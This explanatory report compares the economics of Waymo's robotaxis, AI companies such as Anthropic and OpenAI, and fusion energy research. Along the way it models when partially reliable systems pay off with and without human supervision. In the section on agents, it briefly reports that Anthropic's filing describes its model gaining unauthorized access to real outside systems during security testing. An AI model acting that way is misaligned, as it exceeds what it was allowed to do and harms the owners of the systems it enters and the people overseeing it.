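| Share with a passenger | When | Cost per passenger mile | Cost of a 4.25-mile ride |
|---|---|---|---|
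| 36% | August 2023, the first month of paid service | $2.90 | $12.32 |
| 52.1% | Third quarter of 2026 | $2.00 | $8.51 |
| 58.9% | Second quarter of 2026 | $1.77 | $7.53 |
| 80% | Hypothetical | $1.30 | $5.54 |

The table is based on the assumption that paid miles replace empty ones. If Waymo parked its idle cars instead, the paid share of miles would also rise, but each mile avoided would save only about 18 cents in charging, maintenance and remote help, because the company would still have to pay for the car.

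Driverless taxis still drive many miles empty, although the writer David Zipper, quoted in Streetsblog California (2026), said industry insiders had assured him that empty driving would fall to very low levels. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analyzed 86 million miles that Waymo drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025, and found a passenger aboard for about 54% of them. The average wait between passengers fell to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, and empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8. But the share of miles with a passenger had stayed at 55% to 57% since the middle of that year.

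Human-driven ride-hailing is not much better, as estimates put its share of empty miles above 40%. At 40%, a human-driven car costs between $1.80 and $3.25 per passenger mile, compared with $2.00 for Waymo's Ojai and $2.87 for its Jaguar. Removing the driver has therefore not yet given Waymo a clear cost advantage.

Empty cars also need help. In the third quarter, Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard calculated that the rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Rides fell by 3% between the two quarters but miles rose by 18%, so Waymo needed more remote help to provide fewer rides. Two quarters are too few to show whether the rate per mile is falling.

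### Whether growth is flattening

Waymo's monthly rides in California grew by an average of 15% a month from August 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Abdelhalim. Weekly rides rose only 8% between April and September 2026, from April's peak of 330,400 to about 357,000. At the earlier pace, they would have doubled.

Hubbard's website, The Driverless Digest, has followed the slowdown in a series of articles. The first found that growth was already slowing in early 2026. Matthew Raifman then argued that the growth curve was flattening but that weak demand did not fully explain it. A third article found that rides fell in May and June and suggested that the pause in freeway service might be the cause.

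The newest figures partly support that explanation. Rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose 24% in September, after freeway trips gradually resumed. September's total of 1.53 million was a record and 50% higher than a year earlier. But annual growth had slowed sharply from September 2025, when it was about 182%, according to Donnelly.

A shortage of cars probably wasn't limiting the number of rides. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose 50% in one quarter, as would happen if the fleet grew faster than demand. Hubbard also suggests that Waymo may have been moving cars to prepare for new territory, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

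Waymo's growth has clearly slowed in its established Californian areas, but the new areas could restore it. Its reports to the state covered five counties before the August approval and 18 after it. The November freeway ban will make the next quarter's figures hard to interpret.

### The national business

Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*. In mid-November, with service in 15 cities, it still described its volume as more than half a million. Tech Brew reported that its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had set a target of one million a week by the end of 2026. Waymo would have to almost double its rides in about six weeks to meet that target.

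The target fits Waymo's reported plan to have 8,000 cars by the end of the year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). About 4,000 cars now provide 500,000 rides a week, or 125 per car, so twice as many cars could provide a million if riders wanted that many. At $100,000 each, the 16,000 cars that Waymo plans to add by the end of 2027 would cost $1.6 billion, about a third of its recent loan.

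Human drivers still provide the vast majority of ride-hailing trips. Uber and Lyft together provide about 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, according to Donnelly, or about 17 times as many as Waymo. There is no equally good figure for the whole country, but California has about 12% of the American population. If other Americans used ride-hailing as much as Californians do, the national total would be around 50 million trips a week, and Waymo's share would be about 1%.

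Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, while its revenue rose only 8%, to $372 million. Alphabet does not report Waymo's share of either figure.

Fares give a rough idea of that share. ThePricer cites a Bay Area study from late 2025 in which the average Waymo ride cost $19.69. (Waymo charges 10% to 27% more than Uber and Lyft, according to *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), so a similar ride with a human driver would cost about $15.50 to $17.90.) If the average fare is the same elsewhere, 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $128 million a quarter.

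Based on the estimates for the Ojai and the Jaguar, driving 50 million miles a quarter would cost between $52 million and $75 million. Even if the true cost were three times the higher estimate, or $225 million, it would exceed fares by only about $100 million, a twentieth of the division's loss. Most of the loss must therefore come from expenses not included in the cost per mile, such as engineers, customer support, preparations in new cities and Alphabet's other projects.

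Waymo can spread its engineering costs over more rides, but it would need many more to break even. If Waymo accounts for half of the division's loss, and each extra ride brings in $11 more than the car costs to run, it would need about seven million more rides a week, fourteen times the number it gives now. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each as busy as today's, would add only two million rides a week, and Waymo might have to cut its fares to fill them.

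## Earning money before a system is fully reliable

People often expect language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to avoid the long wait that robotaxis had. Probably the most common reason they give is that customers will pay for a language model that still makes mistakes, while nobody can run a driverless taxi service with cars that still make dangerous ones. Google worked on self-driving cars for almost twelve years before the public could ride in one with nobody at the wheel. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when it often got facts wrong, and was charging for a better version within three months.

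### A model of partial reliability

A partially reliable system is often right but still needs a person to check it or take over. A simple model shows when such a system is worth using. Let p be the chance that the system does a task correctly, and v the value of a correct result, measured by what a person would charge for the same work. Let c be the cost of having a person check the result, and H the average harm from an error that nobody catches.

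If nobody checks, using the system pays when:

p·v > (1 − p)·H, or equivalently p > H / (v + H)

If a person checks every result and redoes the bad ones, the customer saves v each time the system was right. The work saved averages p·v per task, so supervised use pays when:

p·v > c

The condition for supervised use omits H because it assumes, too optimistically, that the checker stops every error before it does any harm. A mediocre system can therefore be worth buying if checking is cheap, even when its mistakes would be very harmful.

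The numbers in the table are invented, apart from the driver's wage cost per mile, which is the estimate used earlier for city driving.

| | Drafting a letter | Changing a program | Driving a mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a correct result (v) | $20 | $150 | $1.33 |
| Chance of a correct result (p) | 80% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Cost of checking (c) | $4 | $25 | $1.33 |
| Harm from an uncaught error (H) | $100 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
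| Average gain if nobody checks | −$4 | −$495 | −$18.67 |
| Average gain if a person checks | $12 | $80 | $0 |
| Reliability needed to go unchecked | 83% | 93% | 99.993% |

A person would need half an hour to write the letter but only six minutes to read it. A programmer would need two hours to change the program but could check the change by running automated tests and reading the code for 20 minutes. The car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. Each mistake costs $20,000 on average, counting many near misses, some dents and a few deaths.

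The car is by far the most reliable of these systems, but it is the only one that saves nothing under supervision. A bad letter does no harm until someone sends it, so a person can quickly check it after it is written. A car's mistake can hurt someone within a second or two, so a supervisor has to watch every mile as it happens. That takes as long as driving and costs about the same, so even a perfect car would save nothing as long as it had a supervisor.

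A robotaxi with a safety driver loses money. Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, would cost an estimated $2.37 or so a mile with a safety driver aboard, compared with $1.95 for an ordinary electric taxi and its driver. Waymo collected fares for rides with safety drivers in 2018 and 2019, but each ride probably cost the company more than an ordinary taxi ride would have.

Improvements to the letter-writing system also pay off sooner than improvements to the supervised car. Going from 80% to 90% saves another $2 per letter, which the developer can charge for immediately. Making the supervised car ten times as reliable increases the saving by only about a tenth of a cent per mile. Nearly all of the $1.33 saving comes when the car no longer needs a human in it to supervise.

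In the model, that day comes when the car makes one dangerous mistake every 15,000 miles. No regulator would accept such a car, and a crash can cost a developer far more than $20,000, as Cruise's did. A robotaxi company therefore needs a much more reliable car than the table suggests before it can start to earn real money, and the last errors before that point take the longest to find.

### What early sales pay for

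Early customers bring in money and also find errors. Millions of people try a language model on tasks that its developers never thought of, and most failures waste a few minutes of their time. A robotaxi developer had to pay a safety driver to sit in each car while it waited for failures to turn up. But customers who believe a false answer won't report it, so a developer hears mostly about the mistakes that are easy to spot.

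On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, filed to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was $693 million, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The filing also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The charge arose because the notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and it took no cash out of the company.

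A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives revenue of $16.96 billion, about twelve times as much as a year before. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times its level a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways, so the comparison between them is rough. OpenAI's operating loss, including pay in shares, was about $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. (Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, gives $10.9 billion, a figure that probably leaves out the shares.)

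| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 3¢ |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | $1.35 |
| Alphabet's Other Bets, including Waymo | $0.37 billion | $2.05 billion | $5.51 |

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about 72 times as much as Other Bets. Waymo took in an estimated $128 million in fares for the quarter, about as much as Anthropic takes in over 17 hours. Anthropic is five years old, while Waymo's project began in 2009.

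Sales have paid for much of Anthropic's development. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. About $3.45 billion was left after its small spending on equipment, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The improvement was recent, with earnings for each dollar spent on computing rising from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

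Dina reports that OpenAI expected about $35 billion in revenue in 2026 and expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in. If cash from customers roughly matched revenue, it would cover about 44% of OpenAI's spending, and investors and savings would cover the rest.

Early revenue also helps a company raise money, which may matter more than the revenue itself. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November. Investors could see that customers were already paying and, by one measure in the filing, spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A robotaxi developer in 2019 could show investors test miles, demonstrations and a target launch date. When Ford lost confidence in Argo AI, Argo had no income to support itself and nothing else that would persuade a new investor.

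Customers may overestimate how much work the systems already save them, so their spending is weaker evidence of those savings than it seems. In 2025 METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and reading and correcting the output took time.

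In terms of the model, c was larger than p·v, and the programmers did not notice. The sample was small, the programmers knew their own code unusually well, and the tools are now out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, the results suggested a speedup, but METR considered them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Programming should be one of the best cases for supervised use, because tests make checking easy. If experts could misjudge how much work checking takes there, buyers in other fields probably can too. Still, a business is unlikely to increase its spending ninefold for long on something that slows it down.

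### Driving also had a product to sell

Some driving systems, like language models, earn money before they are fully reliable. Carmakers have long sold Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise, and Mobileye already had a business selling such systems when Intel bought it.

Tesla's supervised software is the most prominent current example. According to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, it costs $99 a month and came with 75% of the cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026, up from 55% in the second. Tesla says the software accounts for most of its recent demand and has helped produce its largest order backlog in four years.

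The 1.74 million active subscriptions that Tesla reported would bring in at most:

1.74 million × $99 × 3 months ≈ $517 million a quarter

The true figure is lower because Tesla's total includes people who bought the software outright and pay nothing each month, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*. But if only a quarter of the 1.74 million pay the full monthly price, Tesla earns as much from software that needs a supervisor as Waymo probably earns from fares.

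This is not much for a company of Tesla's size. Its revenue for the quarter was $28.05 billion (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*), so even the maximum is less than 2% of the total. It is also less than a fifth of the $2.76 billion that Tesla spent on research and development that quarter (苏). That spending also covers robots and other products. The software probably matters somewhat more to profit than to revenue, because another copy costs little to supply. Tesla cited subscriptions as one reason its gross margin on cars, excluding regulatory credits, rose from 15.4% to 18.1% in a year.

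In the model, driver assistance sells because the owner would be in the driver's seat anyway. Supervising the system adds no wages, so c is small. But v is also small, because she gets a more relaxing drive rather than an hour of free time. An American driver covers about 1,100 miles a month, so $99 a month comes to about 9 cents a mile. Removing a paid driver from a taxi is worth $1.33 a mile, about fifteen times as much. Partially reliable driving systems therefore have a market, but most of the value that attracted investors to robotaxis depends on removing the driver.

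A language model's customers can get much more of its value early. In the table, the supervised letter-writer already delivers $12 of the $20 that a perfect, unchecked one would. How much value customers get early depends on the cost of having someone check the work, which varies between products in both fields.

Waymo's lack of income was also partly its own choice, because Google could have sold the supervised highway system that it abandoned when testers stopped paying attention. That choice cost Waymo years of revenue, but it does not seem to have lost its lead as a result. Tesla sold supervised software throughout those years and still reached driverless service more than five years after Waymo. It has yet to give its private customers a car that drives unsupervised, and in October 2026 it promised this for the following year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder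 question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Early sales clearly helped Tesla pay for its research, but they did not produce a driverless service sooner than funding from a rich and patient owner did.

Tesla is a counterexample to the idea that a company able to sell an imperfect product will move smoothly from there to a fully reliable one. But one case cannot settle the question, because Tesla also chose a harder technical problem.

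Google's inattentive testers also show what is wrong with assuming that the checker catches everything. If she misses a share m of the errors, supervised use gains:

p·v − c − (1 − p)·m·H

A supervised product can get more dangerous as it improves, because the person supervising it may become less careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and that its owner, who has learned to distrust it, misses one mistake in 1,000. If each missed mistake costs $20,000, the average cost is 2 cents a mile. The carmaker then makes the software ten times as reliable, but the owner relaxes and misses one mistake in 50. The missed mistakes now cost 4 cents a mile, twice as much as before. The same could happen to an editor or programmer who has seen a hundred good results in a row.

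### Whether the revenue will cover the investment

A company that can sell its product early can spend far more than one that can't. OpenAI lost more than six times as much in the third quarter as all of Other Bets. OpenAI's expected cash use for 2026 was about 80% above its own forecast, and Dina reports that the company expected to use another $40 billion in 2027 even if its revenue tripled to $105 billion.

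OpenAI therefore depends on patient investors too. In early December 2026 it was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round, which it had already scaled back, and had given investors more time to decide. In October it had reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. (Annualized revenue takes sales over a short period and projects them over a year, so it leaves room for judgment.)

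Most of Anthropic's risk lies in the future. By the time its shares began trading on November 19, it had committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure, compared with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic brings in about $68 billion of revenue a year, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue.

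The comparison makes the payments look harder to meet than they are, because Rijo describes them as running over about two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would come to $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of current revenue. They are unlikely to be even, though, since one equipment lease requires about $25 billion a year for five years, according to Franzen.

Anthropic can't easily reduce these payments if sales disappoint. Tully counted $630 billion of contracts in the October filing, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Its customers can leave much more easily, since usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half and many of those customers have made no long-term commitment. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months. Growth is still fast but slowed from more than 140% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the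 second and third.

Anthropic also pays extra for speed, as happens in the hurried projects that economists have studied. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. It named these contracts as one of two main reasons for the quarter's operating loss. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

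So early revenue does not guarantee that investors will get their money back, and a fall in confidence could hit these companies harder than it hit Argo because they have promised so much more. But unlike Argo, OpenAI or Anthropic would still have a product that customers were paying billions of dollars for if it stopped trying to build better models.

### Agents without a supervisor

Much of the revenue that investors expect depends on AI agents working without human review. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools as a person would. Anthropic wants Claude to take on assignments that last for weeks and eventually to run as millions of copies at once. Nobody could read all of that work, and Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of such systems. The condition for unreviewed work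 is the same as for a robotaxi, p > H / (v + H).

The chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). METR measured the effect in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to AI models. The best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people about an hour. It succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that took people about 15 minutes.

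Newer models can do much longer tasks, so the hour and the 15 minutes are out of date. The relation between them is more useful. If failures arrive at a constant rate as a task goes on, and h is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, the length at which it succeeds with probability p is:

t = h · log₂(1/p)

| Success rate required | Length of task, if h is one hour | If h is one 40-hour week |
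|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 13 hours |
| 93% | 6 minutes | 4 hours |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 3½ minutes |

The formula gives 19 minutes for a success rate of 80%, fairly close to the 15 minutes that METR measured. Much beyond 80%, it is only an extrapolation. It may be too pessimistic for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, and too optimistic for tasks where an early misunderstanding spoils everything after it. But it shows why an agent can complete a week's work in an impressive demonstration and still need a person to check anything longer than half an hour when the customer requires a 99% success rate.

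An uncaught error can also do more harm when an agent can act, because an agent with access to a company's accounts can send a payment itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone follows it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing includes cases in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. According to Franzen, the company also considers it unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the business that uses it, and warns that a severe enough incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

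Agents can nevertheless work around this problem in ways that a car cannot. A programmer can give an agent a copy of the software to work on, run the tests, and delete the copy if they fail. If an agent succeeds half the time and the tests reliably identify a good result, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97), whereas a car gets only one attempt at each intersection. Most of an agent's work can also wait a few minutes for approval, so a company can let an agent prepare a hundred payments and have an employee check only the large or unusual ones.

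These methods work best where tests are good and mistakes are reversible, which is more often true of software than of most other fields. This probably helps explain why Anthropic built its lead among business customers on coding tools. The methods work less well for legal advice or medical decisions, where a person may need almost as long to check an answer as to produce it, and where errors may go unnoticed for years. Companies will be able to sell supervised agents for such work, but how much they can charge will depend on how much expert time the agents still require.

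## Fusion energy from the 1976 plan to the private investment boom

A fusion power station cannot earn money until it makes more electricity than it uses, so the field has depended on governments for most of its history. Driverless cars were delayed despite heavy investment, but fusion's supporters explain its delays by saying that the money never came. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* argues that for much of that time governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level".

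### What a reactor has to achieve

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At more than 100 million °C, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, which cools if it touches a wall. The most developed machine for holding the plasma is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets. Another method uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it fuses before it flies apart.

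The nuclei have to move fast enough to fuse and meet often enough, and the plasma has to keep its heat. Physicists combine these three requirements in one number:

triple product = n × T × τ

Here n is the density in nuclei per cubic meter, and T is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million °C). The confinement time, τ, is the energy in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out. Two tokamaks under construction, SPARC in Massachusetts and ITER in France, are designed to reach a triple product of 6 to 7 × 10²¹.

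Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that the triple product can mislead, because a longer confinement time can make up for low density, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for the wrong temperature. A more direct measure is the energy gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma. At Q = 1, which physicists call scientific breakeven, the fusion power equals the heating power.

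A plant at scientific breakeven would still be a large consumer of electricity. Suppose that it turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and that its heating equipment delivers 40% of the electricity it draws. For each unit of heating, the plant then makes 0.4 × (Q + 1) units of electricity and uses 1/0.4 = 2.5:

| Gain in the plasma (Q) | Electricity made | Electricity used for heating | Gain for the plant |
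|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 5.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Pumps and refrigerators would use some of what remains, so a commercial reactor needs a Q above 10.

### The five paths of 1976

In July 1976, when the oil crisis had made new energy sources urgent, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan described five possible programs, called Logics. All but the first ended in a demonstration reactor. Program costs are in 1978 dollars.

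| Path | First demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | No date | Not given | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century (2005 in the budget) | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

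The planners wrote that on path I, a practical fusion power system "might never be built". From path II to path IV, going faster would make the whole program slightly cheaper, because the government would pay staff and running costs for fewer years. Path V would finish roughly three years sooner than path IV but cost about $5.4 billion more.

Someone later plotted the five paths on a graph along with the actual budget, which ran below most of them, and labeled the lowest path "fusion never". The graph has become the standard evidence that governments underfunded fusion. The physicist Steven Cowley told The New Yorker that the United States had spent close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" (quoted in Steger, 2021).

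### What Congress paid

The table compares the plan's yearly budgets with the appropriations that Rowberg (2000) compiled for Congress in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. Both are in millions of 1978 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Path II | Path III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1980 | 329 | 521 | 297 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 273 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
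| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 168 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 99 |

Early funding was higher than the graph's label suggests. From 1978 to 1985 Congress paid 84% of what path II required, and until 1980 it paid slightly more than the full amount. Budgets then fell when they should have risen to build larger machines. By 1998, when path III was due to deliver its reactor, the government had spent 29% of that path's total.

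Congress had promised far more. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recalls that a 1980 law called for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, which the government never carried out because the energy crisis ended. Each later plan set a later date for the reactor. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025, with the budget nearly doubling by 1996. Congress cut the budget instead, and the program dropped its target date.

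### Whether the money would have been enough

The best argument for the budget explanation is how fast tokamaks improved while governments were building them. These are triple products from Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, in keV seconds per cubic meter:

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
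| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 | JET, Britain | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2027, projected | SPARC, United States | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| 2039, projected | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years, faster than Moore's law. SPARC's target is only eight times the 1995 record. At the old pace tokamaks would have reached it in about five years, but no tokamak has beaten TFTR's result in three decades. (JET's last experiments with tritium, in 2021 and 2023, were aimed at longer pulses, not records.) The record stopped rising when governments stopped completing larger tokamaks that could burn tritium. Congress had TFTR shut down in 1997 and never paid for its successor, the Compact Ignition Tokamak. Dean thought the successor would probably have reached ignition, the point at which a plasma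 heats itself, by 2004.

Dean chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral source. But the plan was more careful than the graph people made from it, which shows only a single line for each budget. The plan listed physics and engineering results alongside funding as things that would set the pace. On path III's budget, the tokamak reactor could come in 1995 if early results were good or in 2005 if they were disappointing. If they were poor, the planners would reassess, and the plan gave no date.

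In the early 1980s physicists found that the more they heated a tokamak's plasma, the faster it lost heat. The government did pay for TFTR, which was meant to reach breakeven, a Q of 1. TFTR was due to start operating in mid-1981 but started in December 1982. It did not burn a full mixture of deuterium and tritium until 1993, and it reached a Q of only about 0.3. JET reached about 0.6 in 1997, with a lower triple product than TFTR, whose record came from a plasma hotter than was useful.

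Fusion research also had good surprises. In 1982 a German tokamak entered a state nobody had predicted, now called H-mode, in which the edge of the plasma holds heat much better and the confinement time roughly doubles. ITER's design depends on H-mode. Nobody could have scheduled that discovery, whatever the budget, but physicists made it because they had a well-equipped tokamak to experiment with.

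The other designs in the plan did much worse than the tokamak. Path III set aside $2 billion to build other kinds of machines, including magnetic mirrors, which hold plasma in a straight tube with strong fields at the ends. In 1984 the best American mirror had a triple product 400,000 times lower than Alcator C's. Two years later the government finished a much larger mirror machine but closed it before its first experiment, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Still, some of the missing money would have gone to designs that were far from a working reactor.

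The planners' cost estimates also look far too low. They budgeted $1.2 billion in 1978 dollars, or about $5 billion today, to build the demonstration reactor. ITER, an experiment that will make no electricity, will cost more than €20 billion. ITER costs more to manage than the demonstration reactor would have, because each member insists on making some of the parts. But management alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, and path III's budget would probably have run out before its reactor was finished.

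Laser fusion is a rough test of what happens when the money does arrive. The American weapons program paid for the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a multibillion-dollar laser in California that began experiments in 2009. Based on simulations, researchers expected it to ignite a pellet in about 2010, but the pellets collapsed unevenly and some of the laser light scattered. Researchers spent 12 years changing the pellets and the laser pulses before a shot on December 5, 2022 released 1.5 times the energy of the laser light. By April 2025 they had raised that ratio to 4.13. The money paid for the laser, but researchers had to run experiments on it to find out what was wrong.

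NIF's gain also excludes the electricity that powers the laser. The blogger needsofthemany98, in *The Star that Never Rises*, puts the 2022 shot's gain for the whole facility at about 0.008. If the laser's efficiency hasn't changed, the 2025 record comes to about 0.02, so the facility still uses roughly 45 times as much energy as the fusion releases. NIF's builders did not design it for efficiency, which a laser power station would need.

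The graph therefore correctly shows that the United States never funded any of the paths that had a predicted date for a reactor, so the predictions were never tested. But it is wrong if it suggests that the funding would have produced a reactor on that date. GAO's *Fusion*, a 1979 report by Congress's auditors, noted that earlier forecasts of this kind had been overly optimistic and that it was premature to assume researchers had found all the problems. With path III's funding, a tokamak with a Q of 10 might well have run around 2000, but a working power station by 1998 seems very unlikely.

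### Why stronger magnets mattered

An advance in another field helped end the long pause after 1995. In 1986 physicists discovered ceramics that carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. The ceramics also keep working in much stronger magnetic fields. Because they are brittle, manufacturers took decades to turn them into long, flexible tape.

A plasma pushes outward with a pressure p, and a field of strength B holds it with a pressure proportional to B². The ratio of the two is called β (beta), and instabilities limit how high it can go. If β and the temperature stay the same, the density can rise with B². Fusion requires two nuclei to meet, so the power from each cubic meter rises with the square of the density:

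power density ∝ n² ∝ β² × B⁴

SPARC's magnetic field is designed to reach 12.2 tesla at the center of the plasma, compared with 5.3 for ITER. At the same β, each cubic meter of plasma would produce (12.2/5.3)⁴ ≈ 28 times as much power. The designers gave up some of this advantage to run at a lower, safer β. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, SPARC's plasma would be four times as dense as ITER's at the same temperature, which gives about 16 times the power density. The plasma also needs to hold its heat for only 0.77 seconds, compared with 3.7 for ITER, so SPARC can be much smaller and cheaper.

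Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the company building SPARC, grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where public money had paid for a series of compact tokamaks with strong magnetic fields. The last of them, Alcator C-Mod, broke records on September 30, 2016, and closed the same day because its government funding had ended (Graziano, 2026, *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*).

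Experts doubted SPARC's magnets more than anything else about it, according to the company's own account, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Physicists and engineers removed that doubt before the large investment came. A full-scale prototype worked in 2021, and investors then put in $1.8 billion. By August 2026 CFS had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets and found them nearly identical. In September Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced its largest order of superconducting tape yet, for its planned power stations. A company can now buy more magnets of this kind.

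### The private investment boom

Private fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in any year of the Fusion Industry Association's survey, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*. That was 70% more than the year before. The figure includes, for the first time, investment in companies that plan to go public, which may explain some of the increase. The association's running total is $14.24 billion for 56 companies.

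This sum seems to include the $1.9 billion that, according to the Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025), companies had already raised when the first survey appeared, although news reports often say the industry has raised all of it since 2021. The American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) reports a higher European count of €13 billion for 77 companies by September 2025. By either count, the boom is modest compared with investment in driverless cars. Waymo raised more in February 2026 alone than the association's 56 companies have ever raised. The boom is still large for fusion, since $14.24 billion is roughly half of what Congress gave magnetic fusion between 1951 and 2000, adjusted for inflation.

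CFS has raised the most, about $3 billion by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*. CFS raised another $1 billion in July, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Helion had raised $1.5 billion and TAE $1.79 billion. The table compares some of the companies' promises with those of the two big public projects.

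| Project | Promise | Position in 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | Net fusion energy (Q above 1) from SPARC in 2025 | SPARC about 80% complete in August; net energy projected for 2027 | About 2 years expected |
| Helion | Net electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024 | Not reached by June; has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028 | At least 18 months |
| TAE | Net energy from a machine called Copernicus around 2025 | Not reached by June | At least 6 months |
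| General Fusion | A demonstration plant running in Britain in 2025 | Not built; the company is testing a smaller machine in Canada | Never met |
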